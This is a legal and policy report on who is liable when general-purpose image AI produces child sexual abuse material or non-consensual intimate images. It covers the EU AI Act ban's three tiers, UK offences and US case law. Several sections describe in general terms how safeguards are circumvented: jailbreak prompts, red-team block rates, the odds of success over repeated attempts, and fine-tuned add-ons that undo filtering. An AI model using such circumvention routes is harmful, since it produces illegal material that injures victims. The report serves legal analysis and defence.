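# Liability for general-purpose AI that can be jailbroken or adapted for prohibited uses

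## How general-purpose models come to produce prohibited material, and who is involved

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of task, including many their makers never planned for. An image generator that designs birthday cards and product mock-ups can often, unless something stops it, also produce sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. Producing some or all of these images is a crime in many countries, and the law has to settle who is responsible for them: the company that trained the underlying model, a business that built a product on it, someone who altered the model in between, or the person who typed the request. Public pressure for an answer grew after users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexualised images of women and children around New Year 2026. An EU ban on certain systems that produce such material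 took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, published figures in *Harm without limits* (2026). In 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to be realistic depictions of such abuse. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. AI material is still a small part of all the abuse imagery they deal with, though they cannot see what people make and keep on their own machines.

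### The two kinds of prohibited material

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, shows a child in sexually explicit conduct. US federal law defines a child as anyone under 18. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the new ban to the EU's AI Act, takes its definition from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. Its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs ahead of the articles) expressly mention wholly synthetic material, so an image can count as CSAM even if it does not record actual abuse. Countries differ on whether drawings and cartoons count, and lawyers still dispute the status of some AI-generated images that show no real child.

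Non-consensual intimate material is realistic imagery, video or audio that exposes an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Under the regulation, consent must be explicit and must cover the making of this particular material, so posting a holiday photograph does not count as consent. Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The person must be depicted realistically, which excludes cartoons, but the setting can be implausible, so a believable naked body on Mars would count. Pictures of someone in a bikini fall outside the definition. While the text was still in draft, Seck and Maier (2026) objected in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that many of the Grok images were of this sort and could still do great harm.

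The term "prohibited material" covers both CSAM and non-consensual sexual images of adults, but they pose different problems for filter developers. CSAM is prohibited regardless of consent, while the status of a sexual image of an adult can depend on whether the person agreed, which the image does not show.

### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained network, stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its job well. The file contains no customer list or terms of use. An image model of the common Stable Diffusion type takes a written request, called a prompt, and a patch of random noise. One part of the network turns the words into numbers, a second uses those numbers to turn the noise into a compressed picture that matches the prompt, and a third unpacks the picture into pixels.

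An AI system is the product that people use. It combines one or more models with an interface and any filters its maker has added. The same model can be used in a system with strict filters and in one with lax filters, and someone who runs the model file on a home computer can leave the filters out. The distinction between models and systems also matters in law, because the EU ban applies to the supply and use of AI systems and does not mention models on their own.

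ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a system in this sense, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how its filters handle a request. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks to see her undressed. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and if it finds a violation, the request goes no further. Otherwise, a second model, which OpenAI has trained to reason about pictures and user intent, examines the text and the photograph. The image model generates a picture only after these checks. The second model then examines that picture and can withhold it from the user.

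Besides these checks on individual pictures, OpenAI runs a slower check on accounts. The company bans people who use its products for illegal activity, and its investigators watch for banned users who come back under new names.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to provoke forbidden pictures. In the sexual category, the filters blocked 89.1% of attempts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, and another 10.4% produced a harmless picture. The remaining 0.52% showed the user a forbidden picture, compared with 1.04% for a sister model and 2.07% for the previous version, though the differences were not statistically significant. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users obtain prohibited material, because the prompts were deliberately hard and the category covers all the sexual content that OpenAI forbids, much of which may be legal.

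Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, someone who keeps trying has a much better chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 0.52% per attempt, a hundred attempts would give a chance of about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance may differ. A hundred blocked sexual requests should also draw attention to the account, which is a good reason to monitor accounts as well as images.

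### Why a model can make what nobody taught it

Systems need such filters because the ability to make prohibited material usually comes with abilities that customers want. Image models learn separate concepts from captioned pictures and can combine them in ways that no training picture did, such as a giraffe in a dentist's chair. A model can combine "child" and "sexual activity" in the same way. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that it is not enough for developers to delete abuse images from the training data, because a model that has learned from pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

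A developer could try to prevent a model from generating sexual images of children by removing pictures of children from any training set that contains adult sexual content. Child-safety organisations recommend this, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have promised to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested how well it works. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions of images. The researchers then trained models on filtered data and, for legal and ethical reasons, tested them with a harmless substitute, images of a child wearing glasses. They could get such an image with high probability in at most 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing a playground, or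 a young woman in response to the word "mother".

Glasses are a simpler addition to a picture than sexual conduct, so the figure of 12 prompts can't be applied to CSAM. But the experiment shows that a concept can remain in a model after a serious attempt to filter it out. Filtering out sexual content has not worked reliably either. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out training images that scored high for sexual content, but other researchers later got explicit pictures from the model.

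Photo editing raises the same difficulty for adults. A good editor must keep a face the same while changing the clothes, pose or background. If its underlying model can also draw unclothed bodies, the editor has most of the capabilities needed to make a fake nude. OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of its newest image models could make sexual deepfakes of real people more convincing.

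### Three routes to the same output

The simplest way to get prohibited material from a model is to ask for it. This works when the system has no effective safeguards or when its maker built it for that purpose. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a "nudifying" app where the customer signs up with an email address and uploads an ordinary portrait, and the first few pictures are free. Such apps are simple enough for children to use.

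If safeguards block a request, a user may try a jailbreak, an input that makes the system produce the prohibited material anyway. A jailbreak does not change the model itself. Providers can study successful jailbreaks and strengthen their filters, but Seck and Maier point out that no technical measure can prevent all prohibited output, and lawmakers have to write rules with that in mind.

The third route is fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A popular form leaves the original weights alone and instead produces a small add-on file that gives the model a new subject, style or ability. Many people call these files LoRAs, after low-rank adaptation. Add-ons are easy to copy and work offline. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts counted 202 specialised models on one dark-web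 forum, including some that reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims.

This route mostly depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, though some companies also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. The charity's analysts have seen that offenders prefer these models because a company hosting a model could keep records and trace its users. Users of some dark-web forums warn each other off hosted services for this reason, and some forums expel members who ignore the warning.

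The legally important difference between the routes is who can still intervene. A company that hosts a model can see a plain request or a jailbreak, block it, learn from it and close the account. Once someone has downloaded the weights and altered them on their own computer, the original developer can't see how the model is used or withdraw it. Attempts to build open models that resist such tampering have so far had limited success.

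### The people involved

Between the first training run and the person in the picture there may be a long chain of people and companies:

- The model developer trains the network and decides whether to publish the weights or keep them.
- Someone else may alter the model, for instance a hobbyist who fine-tunes it or publishes an add-on.
- The system provider develops a product, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. It may have built the product on another company's model. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* tells businesses in that position to consider from the earliest possible stage how people could misuse what they are making, and OpenAI bans those that leave a persistent pattern of problems uncorrected.
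- A host stores and distributes things that others have made: model files on a site such as Hugging Face, an app in an app store, finished pictures on a social network. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to remove illegal content they learn of, but it does not reach a nudifying app that operates outside such a platform.
- The deployer uses a system in the course of professional activity, as an advertising agency does when its staff retouch photographs.
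- The private user does so for personal reasons, and EU law does not count such a person as a deployer. Private users may be very young. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudifying apps, and investigators identified 11 boys as having made the pictures or passed them on.
- The victim is the person whose face, body or voice appears in the material. Victims have often had no dealings with any of the companies involved and may not know which system someone used.

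One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT Images, provides the system and runs it on servers it controls, so it is fairly clear whom to approach first. With an open-weight model, the developer, the add-on's creator, the site that distributes the add-on and the user may have no connection to one another and may live or operate in four different countries. Each can argue, with some truth, that the image would not exist without the other three.

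### Kinds of liability and kinds of fault

The same picture can lead to a regulatory fine, a criminal penalty and compensation for the victim. A public authority can fine a business for breaking a rule. Under the EU ban, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A criminal penalty, which may be a prison sentence, requires a prosecution and a conviction. A fine does not itself bring the victim any money, so the victim usually has to go to court to get compensation from the wrongdoer. The EU regulation still allows prosecution, subject to the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct, and leaves victims to the remedies available under their national law.

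The law also distinguishes degrees of fault. Suppose a company's new photo editor turns out to undress people in photos. The company acted with intent if it wanted the editor to do this or, in many legal systems, if it knew that this was practically certain to happen. It was reckless if it knew of a serious risk, for example because its own testers had reported one, and launched the editor anyway without good reason. It was negligent, even if unaware of the risk, if it failed to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken, perhaps because it never tested the editor on photographs of people. Under strict liability, the company can be liable even if it was careful, and the dispute is about other matters, such as whether the product was defective and whether it caused the harm.

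Serious crimes generally require intent or recklessness, while a claim for compensation can often succeed on negligence and sometimes without any fault. People who contributed to the same image may therefore be in quite different legal positions, such as a developer who published an open model in good faith, a hobbyist who adapted it to make fake nudes from photos of clothed people, and a teenager who uploaded a classmate's portrait.

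## How the EU ban divides responsibility into three tiers

The EU ban is part of Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that are illegal throughout the Union. Two new points in that list, (ba) and (bb), deal with non-consensual intimate material and CSAM respectively. On their own they would make it illegal to supply or use any AI system that "generates or manipulates" such material, which could rule out most capable image generators. A new paragraph, 1a, therefore limits the ban to three situations, or tiers. A regulator with a complaint about a system can work through the wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, in this order:

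1. Does the ban cover this kind of output? If not, the case ends here.
2. Did the company or person under investigation supply the system or use it? Questions 3 to 5 are for suppliers and question 6 is for users.
3. Is making such material the system's intended purpose? If so, supplying it is illegal (first tier).
4. If not, is such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the way the system works, without significant technical modification? If not, supplying it is lawful.
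5. If so, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards, both to prevent such output reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light? If not, supplying it is illegal (second tier).
6. Did the deployer use the system for the purpose of making such material? If so, that use is illegal (third tier).

The answers can differ for each party involved in making the same picture. Suppose an advertising agency uses a photo editor to make a fake nude of a rival firm's spokeswoman. The agency is in the third tier because it set out to make such an image. The editor's provider may be in the second tier or may have complied with the law, depending on the answers to questions 4 and 5.

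Politicians and regulators have described the ban differently. When negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the law, said the EU had "drawn a red line", according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, "This is not a strict prohibition." Berdaï's description is closer to the text, since an image generator that can make prohibited material remains lawful if its provider has a different purpose and adequate safeguards.

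### Which output counts

Point (ba) applies only if the person is identifiable and has not consented. A name, a location or an online username can identify someone, just as a face can. Point (bb) applies even if no child is identifiable, and it also covers live performances.

Several kinds of adult material fall outside point (ba). Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, excludes cartoons, bikini pictures, material made with consent, and nude pictures of invented people and physically impossible bodies. It gives virtual try-on services and mammograms as examples of lawful uses, and it allows doctors to use such systems in an emergency on a patient who cannot consent.

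Paragraph 1b excludes edits to existing intimate material that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of a sexual act. A photographer can brighten a nude portrait or change its background without falling under the ban, but cannot remove a towel from the picture. The exclusion does not depend on consent, so it also covers a tool that sharpens a stolen nude photograph, although other laws may apply. There is no equivalent exclusion for CSAM.

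Face-swapping is a harder case. If someone uses an AI system to put a colleague's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video, the system has arguably generated new intimate material of the colleague, who was not in the original. A court would probably treat it that way, since the ban is meant to stop fake pornography of real people. But a provider might argue that paragraph 1b applies, because the new video shows no more of the performer's body than the original did.

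Point (bb) has its own exception where national law recognises a defence that the conduct was not "without right". Recital 13 mentions police investigations and safety testing.

Critics told Soares that the definition of intimate material is too narrow. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, gave the example of AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. Some women experience these images as a serious violation, but the images expose none of the body parts on the EU's list. Semenzin also argued that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they didn't give it. Recital 12 partly addresses this, because under it providers of systems intended for intimate images are expected to distribute those systems with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

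### Who counts as a supplier or a user

A provider can supply a system by placing it on the EU market or by putting it into service. Putting it into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use or starting to use it itself. The AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU who supply systems in the Union (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

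The third tier covers only deployers, so it excludes people who use a system for purely personal reasons. A company that only hosts other people's apps or model files is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of those systems. A firm that builds a photo editor and uses it in its own advertising is both, and may have to answer all six questions.

### Six example systems

Later sections use the following hypothetical systems, which differ in what their makers intended, what safeguards they have and who controls them after release.

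- The nudifying app turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Its advertisements promise that it works on anyone. Its terms of use, which few customers read, require the consent of the person in the photograph.
- The unfiltered image editor is a general photo-editing service. Its provider advertises it for holiday pictures and product shots and never mentions nudity. It has no filters, and it undresses people in photographs when a user asks in plain words.
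- The filtered image editor offers the same functions, but its provider checks requests and finished pictures and closes the accounts of persistent offenders. Every few weeks someone finds a jailbreak that works until the provider fixes it.
- The open-weight image model is a file that anyone can download and run at home. Its developer removed much of the sexual material from the training data and published the model under a licence that forbids illegal use.
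- The undressing add-on is a small file that a hobbyist has posted on a model-sharing site. It does nothing on its own. Combined with the open-weight image model, it makes the model good at removing clothes from people in photographs.
- The research model belongs to a university laboratory that studies how image models combine concepts. It has no filters, because the researchers want to observe what the model does without them, and only the laboratory's staff can use it.

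### How the wording took shape

The ban on prohibited material was a late addition to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package the European Commission proposed in 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Spain and France asked the other member states to add the ban after the Grok scandal.

Their drafts differed widely, as the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows. Spain wanted to ban systems that make realistic fakes of identifiable people in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts" without explicit consent. The ban would have applied to any system that had this effect, whatever its maker's objective, if significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The Spanish draft had no exception for safeguards, and its reference to private contexts might have covered some of the bikini pictures that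 the final law leaves out. France wanted to ban only systems "designed to" make CSAM or sexually explicit content without consent. That would have covered a nudifying app but probably not a general-purpose chatbot like Grok.

Germany and Slovakia backed the idea of a ban, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes*, and Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's meetings, put one into the draft negotiating position. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted this position on 13 March 2026. The ban covered both intimate images and CSAM. It also introduced safeguards as a factor. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as limited to systems without adequate measures to reliably prevent such output.

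The European Parliament adopted its own version on 26 March. The vote on the whole package was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament's version covered realistic images and videos of identifiable people. It exempted developers and users who had effective measures to prevent such content and avoid misuse (Slaughter and May, *AI Omnibus Update*, 2026).

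Negotiators for the two institutions announced a deal on 7 May. The summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* already lists the three tiers: supplying a system with the purpose of creating the content, supplying one without reasonable safety measures, and using one to create it. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports 174 abstentions. That vote too was on the whole package, so it does not show how many members had doubts about the ban.

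The final wording combines elements of the earlier drafts. The first tier resembles the French proposal. The second tier, like the Spanish proposal, can apply to a provider that never wanted its system to make prohibited material. It applies only if the output was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate.

Parliament had treated safeguards as an exemption, and a company claiming an exemption usually has to show that it qualifies. In the final text, the lack of adequate safeguards is part of the definition of the offence, which suggests that the regulator has to establish it. The standard also changed from "effective" measures to "reasonable and adequate" ones. Deployers no longer have an exemption based on safeguards, because their liability depends on their purpose. The final ban also covers audio, which Spain's draft mentioned but France's did not.

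The treatment of general-purpose systems had a precedent in guidelines the Commission published in February 2025 on the older prohibitions in Article 5, which include harmful manipulation and social scoring. The Commission took the view that these prohibitions also applied to general-purpose systems, and it expected providers to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. But the guidelines are non-binding, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The second tier has made a similar expectation legally binding for prohibited material.

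### The objection to using a simplification law

Some member states doubted that a law meant to simplify the AI Act was the right place for a new prohibition. Finland opposed adding one. It argued that new prohibitions would complicate the negotiations and make the law less predictable for companies, which needed to know well before August 2026 whether the high-risk rules would be postponed. Slovenia supported the aim but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Belgium was waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether the ban could go into this law, and Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. The Council adopted its position 15 days after the deadline for these comments, which left little time for such drafting.

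France replied that existing law left a gap. Criminal law mostly applies after someone has made an image, and the Digital Services Act deals with the spread of illegal material on platforms, so neither kept tools for making such material off the market. The recitals add that a clear ban makes the AI Act simpler to apply, because providers and deployers know what their obligations are.

The French argument is a good reason to have a ban, but not to adopt it so quickly. Finland's main fear did not come true, since the regulation was complete on 8 July, before the August deadline. But the haste meant that providers had to prepare without guidelines, because the Commission published its draft on 2 December, the day the ban took effect. The ordinary timetable might not have helped much, though. The older prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines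 on them that same week.

### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, divide enforcement between them. The AI Office is solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. It would probably deal with ChatGPT Images, and with Grok as part of X. National authorities deal with most other systems, including a typical nudifying app that a small firm has built on someone else's model. They also deal with deployers that are independent of the provider. If an advertising agency used ChatGPT Images to make a fake nude, the AI Office would investigate OpenAI and a national authority would investigate the agency.

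The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises and order a company to give it access to a system. If it suspects a violation, it can open a formal investigation. The company may then offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. Otherwise, it sends the company its preliminary findings before deciding on a fine. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate or ignores a decision. For systems on very large platforms, the recitals say the authorities should start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

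National enforcement started slowly. In June 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had designated an authority to supervise the AI market, Soares reported, and even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed the necessary laws. Berdaï named Italy and Denmark among the few countries that had passed them. Luxembourg's authority could act under data protection law but not yet under the AI Act. More countries may have caught up by December, but the delay matters because these authorities supervise most small nudifying apps.

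### Fines and complaints

Small and medium-sized enterprises face a lower maximum fine than other companies. Their limit is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower, as Jarovsky points out. A nudifying app with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. Somewhat larger companies, which EU law calls small mid-caps, get the same concession for many other breaches of the AI Act but not for this one. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €35 million, five times 7% of its turnover.

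The low limit on fines for small firms weakens the deterrent in the part of the market where the ban's first tier is most likely to apply, because a small operator could treat the fine as a business cost. However, authorities can also order a provider to withdraw a system from the market, and member states can add other penalties, including non-monetary ones.

Individuals and organisations can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission has set up an online complaint tool for systems that fall under the AI Office. Complaints about these systems may take longer if they go to a national authority instead. If the authority has good reason to suspect a violation, it can ask the AI Office to take up the case, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

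### The first day, and the sites that are hard to reach

On 2 December the Commission also sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risks from nudifying apps and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. The Commission sent the requests under the Digital Services Act because an app store or search engine that only leads users to someone else's app is not the app's provider. A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

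Pressure on the large services may reduce the audience for nudifying apps, but much of the material is on other websites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found 50, of whom 46 were women. This figure includes weak traces, such as search results for pages that may never have contained an image. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. More relevant to the ban, 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an AI generation tool next to a politician's portrait or biography.

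Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them outside the EU. They want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and to give app stores, payment companies and web hosts their own duties. The ban applies to a foreign provider that offers its app in the EU, but an authority may struggle to identify the owner or collect a fine. Payment companies and hosts are easier to find, but under the three tiers they are not responsible for an app that someone else provides.

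The Commission's draft guidelines explain how it thinks the new bans apply and add to the guidelines of February 2025. Anyone can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027, so the Commission's reading of the second tier may still change.

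## Intent: systems designed or marketed for prohibited output

The first tier of the EU ban depends on a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The article lists the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material, other statements and technical documentation as evidence. Under the wording on EUR-Lex, supplying a system intended to make prohibited material is illegal however good its safeguards are.

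A system's intended purpose depends on how it is built and sold, not on what its developer privately wants. An engineer who builds and sells an ordinary photo editor does not change its purpose by secretly hoping that people will use it to make fake nudes. A nudifying app is for making fake nudes even if its owner cares only about the subscription money.

Intent is also different from what a system can do. The unfiltered image editor can undress people, but its provider doesn't offer it for that purpose. According to Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images, video and audio. Capabilities matter in the second tier, where safeguards can make the system lawful.

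How most people use a system doesn't determine its intended purpose either. If 60% of the pictures made with the editor were fake nudes, the provider would have a serious problem under the second tier. But the intended purpose would change only if the provider started catering to those users, for example by advertising to them or adding an "undress" button.

Some systems have several purposes, such as an app that offers new hairstyles, new backgrounds and fake nudes. The first tier applies where making prohibited material is "the intended purpose", and a provider could argue that this means the only purpose, or at least the main one. A court would probably reject that argument, because the regulation does not include the words "sole" or "main", and the provider of any nudifying app could otherwise avoid the first tier by adding enough harmless features.

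### Older tests for tools with lawful and unlawful uses

American courts faced a similar problem when copyright owners sued companies whose customers used their products to copy films and music. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. A lower court had found Sony liable and considered infringement the recorder's most conspicuous or major use. The Supreme Court reversed because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a television programme to watch later.

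Under that test alone, the supplier of almost any general-purpose image generator would avoid liability. Even the owner of a nudifying app could argue that adults who want nude pictures of themselves are a substantial market.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) made that defence less useful. Two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses but promoted it as a tool for infringing copyright. The Supreme Court held that a company that actively encourages infringement, which lawyers call inducement, can be liable for that infringement whatever else its product can do. The evidence included advertising to users of earlier infringing services, a decision not to filter out infringing files, and a business model that depended on heavy use of the software. The Court added that a failure to prevent infringement would not have been enough by itself.

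The latest decision in this line is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices of suspected infringement by its subscribers. According to the record companies, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

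The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a supplier must intend the unlawful use, and that a copyright owner can prove intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the supplier induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that some customers break the law and doing too little about it is not enough.

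The other two justices agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule too narrow. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that under that rule, an internet provider could sign up a customer who said a more scrupulous company had cut him off for piracy, without risking liability. She would also have allowed liability for aiding and abetting. Under that approach, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. General awareness that some customers will misuse a product would not be enough.

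If courts applied the majority's rule to image generators, the provider of the unfiltered editor could ignore thousands of complaints without becoming liable. The EU's second tier, by contrast, requires providers to correct reported misuse. There is a practical reason to expect more of a company that hosts an image editor than of Cox. The host receives every request, while Cox could not tell individual users of a connection apart or directly control what they did with it.

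Other laws deal directly with tools. Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which dates from 1998, bans supplying tools that break digital locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily to break such locks.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from breaking them.
- The supplier markets it for breaking them, or someone working with the supplier does so with the supplier's knowledge.

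Because meeting any one of the tests is enough, a supplier can't avoid liability just by not saying what a tool is for, or by pointing to a lawful use that hardly anyone would pay for. The marketing test also covers a supplier who leaves the incriminating advertisements to a business partner. This rule would be useful against nudifying apps, whose owners could pay other people to recommend them.

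The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, takes a narrower approach. Article 6 requires countries to criminalise making or supplying devices, including computer programs, "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer system. The supplier must also intend someone to use the device for such an offence. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They feared that it would be too hard to prove that a device was designed exclusively for crime, but they also decided against covering every device that a criminal could use, which would have included ordinary software. A primary purpose is easier to prove than the "sole intent" that a Texas law on AI systems requires.

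Article 6 concerns hacking tools and does not apply to image generators, but two of its features would suit a law on image generators. The word "adapted" covers people who modify a lawful program for crime, and the requirement of criminal intent protects security researchers who need the same tools as hackers.

### The UK offences

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* uses similar language. Section 72 makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for that use. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 72 covers England and Wales, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too.

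The phrase "made or adapted for use" seems to refer to purpose rather than capability. The developer of the open-weight image model did not make it to produce abuse images, even if some people use it that way. Someone who fine-tunes the model on such images has adapted it for that use.

People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. People who made or adapted it cannot use this defence, presumably because they would almost certainly know what it is for. Police, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom also have defences, and authorised safety testing has its own rules. A hosting company commits no offence if it did not know that a user's file was a generator and removed it promptly on finding out. Prosecutors can charge company directors who consented to the offence or connived at it.

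The offence goes further than the EU ban by covering possession. A private individual who downloads a model adapted to make abuse images can be guilty before making any.

Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law, but starts on a date that ministers choose. The government's legislation website marks the section as prospective and lists no start date, though the site may not be fully up to date. Ministers have been bringing the Act into force in stages. Its offences on pornography that shows strangulation or simulated incest took effect on 6 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026).

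A related offence for fake intimate images, section 99 of the same Act, has already been in force since 29 June 2026. It is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use in generating such images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use, so a defendant who sincerely denies that purpose can still be guilty. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on the draft law's human rights implications, describes this as strict liability.

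The offence also covers tools that generate consensual images. When Hanson and Levitt (2026) proposed it as ministers in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, they said so expressly and included websites, bots and AI models. Suppliers have a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice argue that this burden is fair because suppliers know what steps they took and can show them to the court. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that suppliers had not taken those steps.

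The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, advises police on the new offence. It is not legally binding, and the courts will have to decide how a reasonable person would regard a general-purpose tool.

### Evidence of purpose

The nudifying app is a fairly easy case. Its advertisements and the consent clause in its terms of use both count under Article 3(12) because they are statements by the provider, but the advertisements should carry more weight because customers see them before deciding to pay. The app also has no way of checking consent, and by promising that it works on anyone, the provider tells customers that the app won't try to check.

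Courts have long relied on this sort of evidence. In a 1911 American case, which the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Cox*, the maker of an unauthorised film of a novel was liable for infringing screenings because it had advertised the film for that use.

Heinz and Batista Cabanas report in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* that sellers often market these tools as "AI art" or entertainment. In those cases, a regulator may need evidence beyond the advertising to show intent.

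A button marked "remove clothes" is evidence of intent, because the app's provider must have built that function, named it and offered it to customers. A blank text box is much weaker evidence, because the user decides what to ask for. In some apps, the customer may only upload a photograph, and the app adds a fixed, hidden instruction to make the person nude while keeping the same face. An investigator could find that instruction in the app's code or server records.

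Training data can also be evidence of intent. The provider of an app supposedly made for trying on outfits would find it hard to explain training on matched pictures of the same people clothed and naked. Some pornography in a general collection of billions of images is much weaker evidence. Many nudifying apps may have no training data of their own because they run on someone else's model. For those apps, the app provider's choice of model and any add-ons may be better evidence.

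While the law was still in draft, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil society group that studies automated systems, proposed judging systems by their functionalities, potential applications, objectives and training data. The final law mentions design, training and user-facing functions, but only in the second tier. A provider could argue that they are therefore irrelevant to the first tier. That reading seems too strict, since the definition of intended purpose includes technical documentation, which would normally describe how a system works and what it is for. An authority could also treat the label on a button as a statement by the provider.

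Pricing alone is usually not enough to show intent. A fee for each picture proves little, because ordinary image editors charge the same way. Pricing is stronger evidence if the app gives away a blurred nude and charges to remove the blur, or charges more for undressing than for other edits. In *Grokster*, too, the companies' business model was only part of the evidence.

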